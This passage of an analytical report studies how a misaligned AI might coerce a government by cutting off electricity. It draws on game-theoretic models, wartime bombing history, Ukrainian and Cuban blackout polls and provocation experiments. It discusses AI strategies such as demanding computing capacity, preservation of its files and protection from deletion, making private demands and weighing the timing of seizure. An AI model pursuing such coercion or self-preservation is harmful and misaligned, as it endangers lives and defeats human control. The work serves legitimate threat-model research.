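Thompson thinks that self-interest could restrain even a misaligned AI that people can't punish. His AI wants zinc, which people produce. It can take everything at once, but people will then produce less, or it can take a share each year and leave them enough to keep working. Suppose that taking everything gives it 100 in the first year and 5 a year afterwards, while taking a share gives it 30 every year. With a yearly discount factor of δ, the share is at least as good if

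δ(100 − 5) ≥ 100 − 30,

which means that δ must be at least about 0.74. A patient AI would take the share. It might even set a firm limit on what it takes, since people who trusted the limit would produce more.

Patience helps the AI in a contest of endurance, but here it also protects people, because a patient AI has less reason to take everything at once. Thompson expects the AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan and can have backup copies. This protection weakens if people are trying to delete the AI. An AI with a discount factor of 0.99 that faced a 30 per cent chance of removal each year would value the future as if its factor were 0.99 × 0.7 = 0.69, and it would do better to take everything now.

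This is a good reason to doubt that demands would always escalate until people had nothing left, but a much weaker reason to concede. Thompson's AI never stops taking its 30, and he accepts that his reasoning also covers an AI that enslaves people and keeps them healthy because healthy slaves produce more. The limit on its demands depends on what suits the AI, and it holds only while the AI needs human labour. The growth in power that worries Goldstein could end that need. Thompson replies that a stronger AI might still leave people the work that isn't worth its own time, but the value of that work could become very small.

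An AI that needs a functioning society also has a weaker threat. If it receives 30 a year from people's work, a national blackout cuts off that income. The more it depends on what people produce, the more reason they have to believe its promise to leave them something, and the less reason they have to believe it will keep the power off for months. An AI that needs nothing from people can more easily prolong a blackout, but it doesn't have this reason to stop.

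Even an AI that meant to stop would have to stop at a limit people recognised. Goldstein, following Schelling, argues that countries keep wars limited by respecting obvious lines, such as a coastline or the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons. These lines work best when they protect both sides. A promise never to cut power to hospitals would be clear enough, but an AI has no hospitals, or anything similar, that people could spare in return.

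### Building trust in small steps

The AI and the government could divide the bargain into small exchanges. The AI might restore power to one region for a week, and the government would then deliver a small part of what it had agreed to. People can easily check whether the power is on. Neither side would lose much if the other cheated, and whoever cheated would lose the rest of the deal.

Thompson's last model gives some support to the idea that the AI should go first. In it, the AI has only one chance to take from people, so it has no reason to leave them anything for next year. People respond by producing only what they need to live on. That leaves little worth stealing, so a sufficiently patient AI does better by paying in advance for what it wants. But his AI can only steal from people, trade with them or ignore them. An AI that controlled the electricity supply could also keep the power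 off until people went back to work.

Keeping small promises may be weak evidence that an AI will keep large ones. Suppose people think there is a 50 per cent chance that the AI is trustworthy, and that a trustworthy AI always keeps its promises. If an untrustworthy AI would keep each small promise 90 per cent of the time, because it would gain little by breaking one, then five kept promises should raise people's confidence only to 63 per cent. If it would keep each promise only 50 per cent of the time, their confidence should rise to 97 per cent. A kept promise is good evidence of trustworthiness only if an untrustworthy AI would have been tempted to break it. Similarly, waiting out a blackout is good evidence of determination only if waiting caused large losses.

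What the government hands over matters more than the size of each step. Agreeing to preserve an offline copy of the AI's files gives the AI little new power, and refusing the next demand would do the government about as much harm as before. But if the government hands over a little more computing capacity each week, it is granting the same series of demands as in the earlier example, in smaller steps.

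## Have societies given in when their power, cities and supplies were attacked?

Societies under attack have often held out longer than their attackers expected. Most of those that gave in were also losing the war on the ground, so it is hard to tell how much civilian suffering contributed to their decision.

| Society | What the attacker demanded | Length of the attacks | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
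| Netherlands, 1940 | Surrender | 5 days | Surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam |
| Britain, 1940–41 | Peace with Germany | 8 months of heavy bombing | Refused |
| Germany, 1942–45 | Unconditional surrender | 3 years of heavy bombing | Surrendered after an invasion |
| Japan, 1944–45 | Unconditional surrender | 9 months | Surrendered before an invasion |
| North Vietnam, 1965–73 | An end to its war in the South | 8 years, with pauses | Signed a compromise, then won in 1975 |
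| Serbia, 1999 | Withdrawal from Kosovo | 78 days | Withdrew |
| Ukraine, since 2022 | Territory, among other things | 4 years of attacks on the grid | Still refusing in October 2026 |
| Cuba, 2026 | Political and economic change | 9 months without normal fuel imports | Government still in power in October |

### Britain and Germany

In July 1940, Hitler publicly called on Britain to make peace, and the British government refused. German bombers killed more than 40,000 civilians between that September and the following May, but the government did not change its position. Peace would have left Britain facing a continent under Hitler's control, so the stakes were much closer to permanent submission than to releasing one file from a server.

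Allied bombing of Germany was far deadlier. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1987), whose summary reports first appeared in 1945 and 1946, estimated that the bombing killed at least 305,000 people, wounded 780,000 and left 7.5 million homeless. Its investigators followed the Allied armies into Germany to interview people and collect records.

The raids did destroy many people's wish to continue the war. Germans lost faith in victory and in their leaders, and the Survey concluded that they would have voted to leave the war well before the surrender if they had been free to. They had no such vote, and in 1944 the authorities arrested one German in every thousand for a political offence. More people stayed away from work late in the war, but most kept working.

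The bombing alarmed the leadership too. After British raids on Hamburg in the summer of 1943 destroyed about a third of the city's houses, the armaments minister Albert Speer told Hitler that a series of such attacks might end the war quickly. The British went on to wreck most other large German cities, but no later raid caused the same shock. Germany surrendered only after Allied armies had invaded, though by then, the Survey judged, its economy was so badly damaged that its forces could not have kept fighting for more than a few months.

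Germans also kept some of the supplies that a long power failure would take away. Their food was rationed but nutritionally adequate throughout the war, with about as many calories as the British diet. The Allies never made the electricity system a main target, partly because they thought Germany could easily switch power from one region to another. The Survey found they were wrong and that destroying 95 power stations would have removed more than half of the country's generating capacity. The German case is therefore better evidence of how people live with air raids than of how they live without electricity.

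### North Vietnam's losses

American leaders in 1965 believed that North Vietnam had a breaking point, a level of loss at which it would stop fighting in the South. They weren't trying to overthrow the government in the North, so they thought it could give up without losing power. Mueller (1980), in *The Search for the "Breaking Point" in Vietnam*, asked whether the belief in a breaking point was foolish.

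He estimated that 500,000 to 600,000 communist soldiers died in battle, well below the official American count of 950,765, which officers had reasons to inflate. That was 2.5 to 3 per cent of a population of 20 million, which included the 16 million people in the North and about 4 million southerners he considered loyal to it. Of the hundreds of participants in 100 international wars since 1816, only a few had lost more than 2 per cent, nearly all in the two world wars. Japan had lost 1.4 per cent when it surrendered in 1945.

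Both numbers in Mueller's fraction are uncertain. If he had divided by Vietnam's whole population of about 30 million, the loss would have been 1.7 to 2 per cent. *The War in Numbers* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge history of the war, describes most of the available statistics as problematic, except those on American troops. Vietnam's government announced in 1995 that its side had lost 1.1 million soldiers since 1954, about twice Mueller's estimate.

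North Vietnam's losses of 3 per cent would equal 1.5 million deaths in the earlier example of a country of 50 million people. That is about 25 times the roughly 59,000 deaths in the invented 60-day outage in which reserves ran out. But North Vietnam's losses were spread over about ten years, which would be around 400 deaths a day in a country of 50 million, whereas the invented outage killed 1,200 people a day from its third week. Mueller's figure is also for soldiers, and a government may find it harder to accept the deaths of hospital patients and small children.

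Mueller thought that the Americans had made a reasonable mistake, because states nearly always stop fighting long before they have lost as much as North Vietnam did. In Korea, the communist side accepted something close to the pre-war border after losing less than 0.2 per cent of the combined population of China and North Korea. Mueller also cites Rosen's finding, from 40 wars, that the stronger side wins about 60 per cent of the time when it has the lower cost tolerance. North Vietnam is good evidence that a society can bear losses this heavy, but not that most societies would.

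In a reply published with the article, the political scientist Richard Betts argued that Mueller had underrated North Vietnam's stakes. Its leaders saw the South as part of their own country, so there may have been no level of losses at which they would give it up. Betts also thought "bending points" mattered more than breaking points. The United States stopped increasing its troops after the communists' Tet offensive of 1968. In January 1973, after heavy bombing of Hanoi, North Vietnam signed a peace agreement that delayed its victory, while the United States dropped its demand that northern troops leave the South. Each side made concessions to get the other to stop, and North Vietnam later conquered the South.

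### Ukraine

Russia began large-scale attacks on Ukraine's electricity system in October 2022. One evening that November, President Zelensky said that more than 10 million people had no power. In the spring of 2024, Russian strikes knocked out about 9 gigawatts of generating capacity, equal to roughly half of the previous winter's peak demand. In January 2026, during severe frost, one attack left about 6,000 apartment buildings in Kyiv without heating. Outages have been frequent and long, but engineers have repeatedly restored the supply, and most people have had electricity for part of the day.

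The Kyiv International Institute of Sociology (KIIS) regularly asks Ukrainians how long they are willing to endure the war. The table gives the share who answer "as long as necessary".

| Survey | As long as necessary |
|---|---|
| May 2022 to May 2024 | 71–73% |
| Late January 2026 | 65% |
| Mid-February 2026 | 52% |
| Early March 2026 | 54% |
| Summer 2026 | 61% |
| September 2026 | 62% |
| October 2026 | 62% |

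The early figures, in Re: Russia's *No illusions* (2025), come from four surveys with almost identical results. Readiness to endure then fell and partly recovered. It looked strong in January 2026, and Re: Russia's *Between The Inevitable and The Unreliable* (2026) reported that bombardment and power cuts had not weakened the spirit of resistance. *A grim reality and a brighter future* (2026), from the Warsaw research centre OSW, also found nearly two-thirds of Ukrainians ready to continue during the harshest cold. Within weeks, according to RBC-Ukraine (2026), the figure had dropped by 13 points, much more than sampling error would explain.

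KIIS's director, Anton Hrushetskyi, called the drop worrying but possibly temporary. In Ukrainska Pravda's *Fewer Ukrainians now willing to endure war* (2026), he compared it to a similar dip in early 2025 that had later reversed. This drop seems to have been temporary too. bne IntelliNews' *Ukrainians' willingness to endure the war rebounds to 61%, KIIS poll finds* reports that the figure was back at 61 per cent by the summer. Ukrainians' losses kept growing while their willingness to bear them recovered, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people have a fixed cost tolerance that they use up day by day.

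The heaviest bombardment does not reliably go with the lowest readiness to endure the war. Dovhaniuk (2026), in *Poll*, reports that 72 per cent of people in Kyiv were ready to endure the war for as long as necessary in September, ten points more than in the country as a whole, despite jet-powered drone attacks on the capital. In March, readiness was lowest in the east, at 43 per cent.

In October, 92 per cent of Ukrainians surveyed said that Russia's attacks were meant to destroy the economy and make life unbearable so that Ukraine would surrender, according to UA.News' *Most Ukrainians do not believe the war will end before the second*. The survey left out people who had moved abroad since the invasion and those under Russian occupation. If the people who found the war hardest to bear were more likely to leave, the results overstate how determined Ukrainians were as a whole.

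KIIS asks separately about giving up territory, and the answers depend heavily on what Ukraine would have to do. Each cell below shows the percentage opposed, then the percentage willing. The first two columns come from Euromaidan Press' *KIIS* (2025) and the third from Censor.NET's *53% of Ukrainians oppose territorial concessions*.

| Proposal | May–June 2025 | September–October 2025 | November–December 2025 |
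|---|---|---|---|
| Territorial concessions in general | 52 / 38 | 54 / 38 | 53 / 33 |
| Handing over land that Ukraine still holds | 78 / 15 | 71 / 19 | 66 / 18 |
| Freezing the front without recognising Russia's claims | 48 / 43 | 56 / 35 | 50 / 39 |

Ukrainians' answers depend most on what they are offered in return. In another KIIS survey in September 2025, 74 per cent would have accepted a frozen front line if it came with reliable security guarantees and a path into the European Union. bne IntelliNews' *Majority of Ukrainians back peace deal with territorial concessions if framed positively* (2026) reports that 61 per cent would support a deal with territorial concessions if it brought EU membership by 2027, security guarantees and money for reconstruction.

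The most recent survey, from 8 to 16 October 2026, asked Ukrainians about ceding the whole of Donbas, the eastern region that Russia partly occupies, in exchange for security guarantees. Interfax-Ukraine's *Majority of Ukrainians oppose ceding Donbas for security guarantees* (2026) reports that 61 per cent rejected this outright and 35 per cent were open to it. The same people may therefore accept one bargain and refuse another that would end the same suffering. Many fear that Russia would attack again if it gained more territory. An AI that had cut off a country's power would likewise have to convince people that it would not attack again if they gave in.

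### Cuba's year of blackouts

Cuba is the clearest case in 2026 of a country losing electricity while a stronger one makes demands of it. In January, President Trump threatened tariffs on any country that supplied oil to Cuba. AP's *Islandwide blackout hits Cuba as it struggles with deepening energy crisis* (2026) reports that his administration wants the Cuban government to release political prisoners and open up its politics and economy. Unnamed sources told AP that the administration also wants President Miguel Díaz-Canel to leave office.

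Ya Libnan's *Cuba's power grid collapses again* (2026) reports that by September only one tanker of fuel had arrived since the restrictions began, and that Cubans regularly went more than 30 hours without electricity even when the national grid was working. The whole grid had collapsed eight times by mid-October, according to The Rio Times' *Cuba Energy Crisis Explained* (2026). On 25 October, a line failure cut off two eastern provinces, according to The Rio Times' *Cuba Grid Fails Again in 2 Eastern Provinces* (2026). Cuba's power stations were old and failing long before January, so American pressure did not cause all of this.

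Cuba has not done what Washington wants, though in June its National Assembly approved reforms to open up the economy. Rios and Oppmann (2026), in *Cuba hit with nationwide blackout as US pressure continues*, report that a Cuban minister denied any connection between the reforms and US pressure, while the State Department dismissed them as superficial. The two governments held talks, but diplomacy had stalled by September.

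Washington's assurances have been weak. In March, Trump said that he could do anything he wanted with Cuba and that he expected to have the honour of taking it. This gives the Cuban government little reason to believe that releasing prisoners would bring back the oil. Its refusal is also poor evidence of what the Cuban public would choose, since Cubans can't vote the government out of office. A woman waiting for a bus in Havana told reporters in September that no one could stand the constant blackouts.

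### Why did the Netherlands, Japan and Serbia surrender?

The Dutch surrender in 1940 looks like the simplest example of terror bombing succeeding. On 14 May, four days after invading, German forces demanded the surrender of Rotterdam. Bombers destroyed the city centre while the two sides were still negotiating, killing at least 800 people and leaving about 80,000 homeless. The Germans then threatened to do the same to Utrecht, and the Dutch commander, Henri Winkelman, surrendered his forces that day.

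The Netherlands was already close to defeat, however. German troops had broken through its main defences, German tanks had reached Rotterdam, and the queen and her ministers had fled to London. Further resistance could have delayed defeat by only a few days, and another city would have been destroyed. The bombing probably determined when the army surrendered, but Germany would probably have won without it. The government in London and the Dutch navy continued the war from abroad.

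According to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, Japan's leaders went to war expecting the United States, as a democracy, to compromise rather than accept the losses that fanatical Japanese resistance would cause. Instead, Japan gave in after nine months of air attacks that killed about 330,000 civilians. By then, the average diet had fallen to about 1,680 calories a day, and about a quarter of city dwellers had fled or been evacuated.

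Japanese public confidence fell fast. In June 1944, 2 per cent of people thought their country would probably lose. The share who doubted that it could win was 19 per cent by March 1945, 46 per cent in June and 68 per cent just before the surrender. In interviews after the war, 64 per cent said they had reached a point where they personally felt unable to go on, most often because of the air attacks. They were answering questions from the country that had just defeated and occupied theirs, which may have affected what they said. The Survey also thought that most of them would have gone on and faced death if the Emperor had ordered it.

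Japan's surrender therefore depended on a few leaders, and historians disagree about what moved them. The Survey attributed the surrender to air supremacy and the leaders' realisation that their forces could no longer protect the population. It also claimed that Japan would have surrendered by the end of 1945 even without the atomic bombs, the Soviet declaration of war or a planned invasion. Some historians give more weight to the two atomic bombs. Tsuyoshi Hasegawa argues that the Soviet attack on 9 August mattered more, because it ended Japan's hope that Moscow would broker better terms.

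The political scientist Robert Pape thinks that Japan's generals gave up because they lost confidence in their ability to repel an invasion. He bases this on timing, since American bombers had burned much of Japan's largest cities by early summer, but the government did not surrender until August, after the Soviet Union had overwhelmed Japan's army in Manchuria. The bombing could still have been a cause, because losses can build up for months before leaders act on them. The Allies also let the Emperor stay on his throne, which made the surrender less total than they had originally demanded.

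Serbia in 1999 is the case closest to the hostage scenario. NATO demanded that Slobodan Milošević, the Yugoslav president, withdraw his forces from Kosovo and admit an international force. On 2 May, after almost six weeks of bombing, NATO aircraft used carbon fibres to short-circuit the grid and cut power to about 70 per cent of the country. The next day, NATO spokesman Jamie Shea said that NATO "has its finger on the light switch" and could turn off the power whenever it wanted. Later that month, NATO began destroying electrical equipment with explosives. Milošević accepted NATO's terms on 3 June, and the bombing, which killed about 500 civilians, ended a week later.

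Stephen Hosmer, who studied the decision for RAND in 2001, concluded that Milošević gave in mainly because he expected much heavier bombing of the country's infrastructure if he refused. That would fit Schelling's view that coercion works through harm still to come. Others emphasise that Russia had stopped backing him, that NATO was discussing a ground invasion, or that the final terms were milder. NATO dropped its earlier demand for access to all of Yugoslavia, and the United Nations took charge of Kosovo's administration. These pressures all came within a few weeks, so the effect of the power cuts can't be isolated. The demand also concerned one province rather than Serbia's survival, although losing Kosovo was very painful for many Serbs.

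### How often do threats and bombing succeed?

Pape compared 33 air campaigns in *Bombing to Win* (1996). He found that bombing civilians to make them suffer almost never coerced a government, whereas bombing that ruined its military plans sometimes did. He argued that modern states can bear heavy civilian losses for important territorial aims, and that frightened people tend to become passive rather than rebel. In 2001, Michael Horowitz and Dan Reiter ran statistical tests on a larger set of cases and also found that coercion succeeded more often when the target's military was vulnerable, but not when its civilians were.

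This is the best comparative evidence against the claim that an AI could win just by making people suffer. One weakness is that the two kinds of attack overlap. A power failure hurts civilians but also stops factories, trains and military communications, so an AI that turned off the grid might be doing both.

Bombing campaigns are also only part of the record, because a threat can succeed before anyone carries it out. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011) introduced a dataset of compellent threats, which demand a change in behaviour. Sechser and Fuhrmann's chapter *Standoffs* analyses more than 200 of them and finds that states with nuclear weapons succeed no more often than others. Their 2013 article *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* puts the success rate at about 20 per cent for nuclear states and 32 per cent for the rest, counting a threat as successful only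 if the target met all the demands without large-scale fighting.

Nuclear states can do terrible damage to countries that can't hit back in kind, so their low success rate suggests that the power to hurt is not enough to make threats work. Sechser and Fuhrmann's explanation is that a nuclear strike would do so much harm to the state that launched it, perhaps through lost allies and reputation, that few people believe it would strike over a minor dispute. An AI might not have allies or a reputation to lose, so its threats could be more believable. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, find a somewhat higher success rate for nuclear threats, 30 per cent, and expect that being able to inflict much more damage than an opponent helps in some crises.

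Organisations face a similar choice when criminals attack them with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until it pays. Coveware, a firm that negotiates with the attackers, reported that 23 per cent of the victims it dealt with paid in the third quarter of 2025, down from 85 per cent at the start of 2019. In a 2025 survey by the security company Sophos, about half of the organisations with encrypted files had paid. Coveware's figure is lower partly because it includes cases in which criminals only stole data, and paying gets the victim only a promise not to publish it. A company with good backups can often recover without paying, but a country has no spare power grid. A company also usually gives up money, which is a much smaller concession than territory or military power.

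### Would people hold out against an AI in the same way?

In March 1939, German leaders told the Czechoslovak president, Emil Hácha, that they would bomb Prague unless he accepted occupation. He signed within hours and no bombs fell, so Prague doesn't count as a bombed city that gave in. Cases like this are easy to miss, and omitting them makes societies look tougher than they are.

Studies of actual outages can understate how often governments give in, because they miss those that conceded to the threat alone. Suppose 100 governments face the threat of an outage. If 60 concede at once and 10 of the other 40 concede after the power goes off, a study of only the outages will find that 25 per cent gave in, when the true figure is 70 per cent. The war-of-attrition models in which some players never concede also predict many early concessions. Sechser's dataset reduces the problem by including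 threats that worked without violence, but researchers can't count threats that stayed secret or governments that complied before anyone threatened them. The data can also overstate how readily societies give in, if coercers mostly threaten governments they expect to concede.

Much of the record shows how long governments held out, not how long their citizens wanted to. Germans would have voted to stop and many Japanese felt unable to continue, but neither had a say. A democratic government in a blackout might concede sooner than those two did, though Britain and Ukraine are evidence against assuming so. Both carried on under elected governments, and polls in Ukraine show majority support for doing so. An outage might also make it harder for a dictatorship to keep an unwilling population at work, if it couldn't communicate with its police or pay them.

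Most of the societies that held out had help from abroad. When the United States mined North Vietnam's harbours in 1972, American military experts thought that the Soviet Union and China could replace the lost seaborne supplies by rail. Ukraine has received weapons, money, repair equipment and electricity from other countries. Japan had lost its last major ally and most of its imports by the summer of 1945, and it surrendered. If an AI cut off the power in one country, neighbouring countries could send fuel and generators, but they would have less to spare if many countries lost power at once. People would then be closer to Japan's position than to Ukraine's.

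None of the societies in the table lost all of its electricity for weeks, so none has experienced what an AI might threaten. Iraq came closer in 1991. Coalition air attacks disabled almost 90 per cent of its generating capacity, but for more than five weeks Saddam Hussein refused to leave Kuwait unconditionally, until a ground offensive drove his army out. His refusal is very weak evidence of how long Iraqis would have chosen to go without power and clean water.

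The attackers in these cases also suffered and got tired, and the defenders counted on it. Mueller quotes Ho Chi Minh's prediction that the Americans would kill ten of his people for every soldier they lost, but that "it is they who will tire first." An AI that doesn't tire would take away this reason for hope. How much that matters depends on whether people hold out because they expect the other side to quit. Mueller thinks North Vietnam would have kept fighting even without any sign that American support for the war was weakening. In October 2026, 39 per cent of Ukrainians expected the war to last until 2028 or later and only 10 per cent expected it to end that year, yet 62 per cent were willing to endure it for as long as necessary.

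## Why do threats make some people hold out and others give in?

A threat means people can expect more harm if they refuse, which should make them more willing to give in. But it can also make them angry, or make conceding feel like a humiliation that invites more threats. Whether an outage raises or lowers a society's cost tolerance depends on which effect is stronger. In survey experiments, that depends largely on whether people think an opponent caused the harm and on what they would have to give up.

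### Anger at being pushed

Psychologists use the word "reactance" for the urge to restore a freedom that someone else is trying to restrict. Someone who would happily close a window if asked may refuse if ordered to. In 2023, the political scientists Kathleen Powers and Dan Altman argued that coercion between countries sometimes fails for this reason, and reported survey experiments that support the idea.

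Much of the research on reactance concerns gentler pressure. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Words that trigger*, pooled studies of forceful health messages with 10,658 participants in total. According to PsyPost, results in this field vary widely between experiments. Krpan and Dolan, in *You Must Stay at Home!*, ran three studies of commands like the one the British prime minister gave in March 2020, and found that people felt threatened and angry on reading them. But people can resent an order and still obey it, so their anger is only weak evidence that they would hold out through a blackout.

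Better evidence comes from research on provocation, in which a threat or attack makes the target more determined. Al-Qaeda arguably meant the attacks of 11 September 2001 to reduce America's military presence in Saudi Arabia, but the United States responded by invading two countries. Historical cases like this are a poor test of provocation because a country that fights after an attack may have been willing to fight all along.

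In *Coercion and Provocation*, Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019) therefore tested the idea with an experiment. In 2016, they asked 1,761 Americans recruited online to read about a dispute with China over American military flights in the East China Sea. Some participants read only the background. Others also read that China had shot down an American plane and killed its pilot. The table shows the percentage of each group willing to take various actions to uphold America's claims.

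| Willing to | Background only | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Use military force | 40 | 64 |
| Accept at least a low risk of war | 42 | 58 |
| Accept some economic costs | 57 | 66 |
| Accept some American military deaths | 27 | 38 |
| Accept more than 3,000 such deaths | 5 | 7 |

The attack raised Americans' support for using force from a minority to a clear majority, but hardly any of them became willing to accept very heavy losses. In the hypothetical outage where reserves ran out, more than 3,000 people died in the first two weeks. However, these Americans were considering access to a distant sea, and they might have accepted far more deaths to keep their own independence.

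A third group read that the pilot had died when his plane crashed in a storm. They were no more willing to stand firm than people who read about no death, so an American's death alone wasn't enough to provoke them. Two more groups read that a Chinese plane had flown dangerously close to an American one. Of those told that the planes had narrowly missed each other, 46 per cent would use force, compared with 58 per cent of those told that the planes had collided and the American pilot had died. China had behaved the same way in both versions.

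Dafoe and colleagues think people were defending their country's honour and its reputation for not backing down. Participants who read about the collision didn't judge China to be more aggressive or more powerful than those who read about the near miss did, so new information about China can't easily explain the difference. After reading about the attack, participants also gave more weight to punishing China and honouring the pilot, and less to the risk of war.

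Provoking people makes them harder to coerce, and this can make a coercer's threat more believable. *Provocation, Bargaining, and War* (Cho, Haynes and Yoder, 2024) shows this in a bargaining model in which threats increase the target's resolve. A bluffer would rather not make its target more determined, so a coercer that does so anyway is more likely to be serious. An AI that loses almost nothing by waiting could therefore still show that it was serious by enraging people, but they would then be more determined to resist.

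### Things that people refuse to trade

A protected value is something that people refuse to give up for any amount of money or, in some cases, any number of lives. Dill, Howlett and Muller-Crepon looked for such values in an experiment with 1,160 Ukrainians in July 2022 for *At any cost* (2024). They repeated it with 2,580 people between December 2024 and January 2025 for *Do Ukrainians still prefer self-defense against Russia at any cost?* (2026).

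Participants chose between two strategies for pursuing the war, and did this four times. Each strategy came with projected civilian and military deaths, a risk of a Russian nuclear strike, an amount of territory to give up, and a political outcome (full independence, neutrality, or a Russian-controlled government in Kyiv). Because the researchers combined these features at random, they could work out how much each one changed the chance that people would choose a strategy.

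In the later experiment, a Russian-controlled government lowered that chance by about 31 percentage points, compared with 36 in 2022. Giving up Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk lowered it by 12 points, compared with 20. The number of deaths and the nuclear risk each changed people's choices by less than 6 points when the two strategies differed in territory or political outcome, but they mattered much more when both strategies led to the same result.

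Half of the later participants considered up to 160,000 military deaths in a year and a 45 per cent nuclear risk. The other half considered up to 24,000 military deaths in three months and a 15 per cent nuclear risk. The two groups gave similar answers, although the 45 per cent risk had a somewhat larger effect than the 15 per cent risk.

Dill and colleagues conclude that Ukrainians reject Russian control at any cost. But people may have treated 24,000 and 160,000 deaths alike because they couldn't picture the difference. In that case, they might react much more strongly to 160,000 actual deaths than they did to the number on a tablet.

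The share of people with a protected value may also be smaller than it looks. When only one of two strategies led to a Russian-controlled government, participants picked the other about 76 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent in 2022. If 52 per cent of people always rejected Russian control and the other 48 per cent looked only at the deaths, the second group would still reject Russian control half the time by chance, and the total would be 76 per cent. Perhaps half of Ukrainians, then, would refuse this outcome however great the losses. That share isn't the probability that their government would be a never-concede type.

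Protected values also apply to only some demands. In surveys in July 2022 and May 2023, Zeitzoff and a colleague found that Ukrainians were flexible about some issues in peace talks and treated others as red lines. People almost anywhere would probably treat an AI's demand to control the government as a red line, but probably not a demand to preserve a copy of its files.

Offering payment may not help the coercer either. In a 2007 study, Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues asked Israeli settlers and Palestinians about peace deals that compromised on things many of them held sacred. Adding money to a deal made the people who held those things sacred angrier, whereas a painful symbolic concession by the other side made them less opposed. An AI that offered free electricity in exchange for political power could therefore increase resistance to its demand. It is hard to think of a symbolic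 sacrifice by an AI that people would recognise as one.

### Do people rally behind their leaders?

Public support for leaders sometimes jumps after an attack. In Gallup's polls, President Bush's approval rating was 51 per cent just before the attacks of September 2001 and 90 per cent about two weeks later. Dill and colleagues note that recent research casts doubt on whether large military disputes generally increase support for leaders, although President Zelensky gained a lot of support, which faded slowly.

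Approval of a leader may be connected to willingness to suffer, though the two are different. In the Ukrainian experiment, people who trusted the president more were less willing to accept concessions. Trust may have made them more determined, or determined people may have trusted the president more because he refused to give in.

Leaders who stir up public anger can also make it harder for themselves to back down. In *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes*, Dafoe, Liu and colleagues (2022) draw on two survey experiments and a quasi-experiment in China to argue that leaders who complain of foreign provocations face more public disapproval if they then fail to act tough. A government would therefore find it easier to concede quietly if it had called the outage a technical fault rather than an attack on the nation. This gives an AI a reason to make its demand in private. States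 often make private demands too, and the East China Sea researchers suggest that this may be to avoid provoking the target.

### What wears people down

Deaths usually reduce support for a war, but the early ones seem to matter most. Mueller found in the 1970s that each tenfold increase in casualties lowered American support by about the same amount.

Suppose that each tenfold increase in deaths lowers support for holding out by 10 percentage points. In the invented outage in which reserves ran out, 144 people had died after three days, 3,840 after 14 days and 59,040 after 60. Support would fall by 14 points between day 3 and day 14, but by only 12 points over the next 46 days, when more than nine-tenths of the deaths occurred. By this rule, a government that still had the public's support after two weeks would already have been through more than half of the decline from day 3 to day 60.

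That is probably too optimistic. The rule comes from wars abroad, which Americans followed in the news from warm houses. Cold, hunger and lack of sleep affect people directly and could become harder to bear in the second month, even if the death toll no longer shocked anyone. Kertzer's experiments suggest that the same losses would also matter more to some people than to others.

People may be even less willing to hold out when suffering is unequal. Douglas Kriner and Francis Shen found in survey experiments that Americans would accept fewer military casualties after learning that poorer communities suffered more of them. A power outage would also cause unequal suffering, because some families would have generators while others would run out of oxygen for a sick relative.

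Evidence is mixed on whether the worst-affected people are the first to want a deal. Ukrainians who had suffered more from the war were less opposed to concessions, although no more sensitive to further deaths. But people in places that had seen more shelling didn't become more willing to concede between the two experiments. Dill and colleagues cite research on Syrian refugees and in Colombia that links exposure to violence with more willingness to settle, and research in Israel that links it with harder attitudes.

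One reason may be that people start with different outlooks. Civil War Paths' *What do Ukrainians Think About the Prospects for a Peaceful Settlement* distinguishes people who see the war mainly as an injustice from those who think mainly about surviving it. These outlooks seem hard to change with messages after long exposure to war. If the same is true in a blackout, a working water pump might do more than speeches to keep people going.

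People may also blame their own government. Ryan Shandler and Miguel Alberto Gomez found that a 2020 ransomware attack on a hospital in Düsseldorf reduced Germans' confidence in their government. A national outage would give people much more reason to ask why nobody had protected the grid. Some might want ministers to resign before they wanted anyone to resist the AI.

The hardest demand to refuse may be one that seems trivial compared with the deaths in the crisis. A family whose grandmother is dying because she can't get dialysis will ask why the government won't just let the AI use another data centre. The answer depends on demands the AI hasn't made yet, and a minister would have trouble explaining to people without electricity an argument that starts from the last of three demands and works back to the first.

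People sometimes refuse small demands on principle. In the 1790s, French officials asked American diplomats for bribes before they would negotiate. Dafoe and colleagues describe the reaction in the United States as near hysterical, with the slogan "Millions for defense but not one cent for tribute." But the French were not threatening to cut off essential services, so Americans risked less by refusing than people would in a crisis that interrupted treatment such as dialysis.

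### Would people feel provoked by a machine?

People seem to resent unfair treatment less when it comes from a computer. In a 2003 experiment by Alan Sanfey and colleagues, 19 people played a game in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Participants turned down stingy offers from human players more often than the same offers from a computer, even though refusing cost them the same amount in both cases.

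This suggests that people might give in to an AI more readily than to a foreign army. But the computer in that game had nothing to gain from a larger share, and it made no threats. An AI that cuts off a country's power and demands something for restoring it looks much more like an enemy.

How people explain the outage could matter more than its actual cause. In the East China Sea experiment, the storm didn't increase support for force, while the collision raised it by 12 points and the deliberate attack by 24. If people think a program has malfunctioned, they may treat the blackout like the storm and want the quickest repair, even if that means meeting the program's demands. If they think the AI chose to hurt them, they may react as they would to an attack. People can become furious without proof, as Americans did in 1898 when the battleship *Maine* sank and nobody knew whether Spain was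 responsible.

Visible deaths also affect how people respond to attacks. In an experiment published in 2022, Ryan Shandler and three colleagues showed people in the United States, Britain and Israel simulated television reports of terrorist attacks, including cyberattacks. Among the cyberattacks, only those that killed people produced strong support for retaliation, and anger explained this support better than fear did.

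Many of the early deaths from an outage would be hard to see, as in Spain, where most appeared only in estimates of excess deaths. Such deaths would probably cause less outrage than a single pilot whose name and face were on the news, at least until researchers or journalists connected them to the AI, and by then people might already be exhausted.

Some people might even take the AI's side. In a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to AI and animals, a fifth of American adults believed that some AI systems were already sentient, and 38 per cent supported legal rights for sentient AI. These people weren't thinking about an AI that held their city hostage, but if the AI first demanded not to be deleted, some of them might consider that reasonable. People's connection to the coercer also mattered in Ukraine, where ethnic Russians in the later experiment were less opposed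 to Russian control than ethnic Ukrainians in the same places.

Widespread worry about AI isn't enough to predict whether most people would resist its threats or give in. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of Americans said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, up from 37 per cent in 2021. Someone afraid of AI might refuse to give it any power, or might think resistance is hopeless and want to settle early.

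### Answers, actions and decisions

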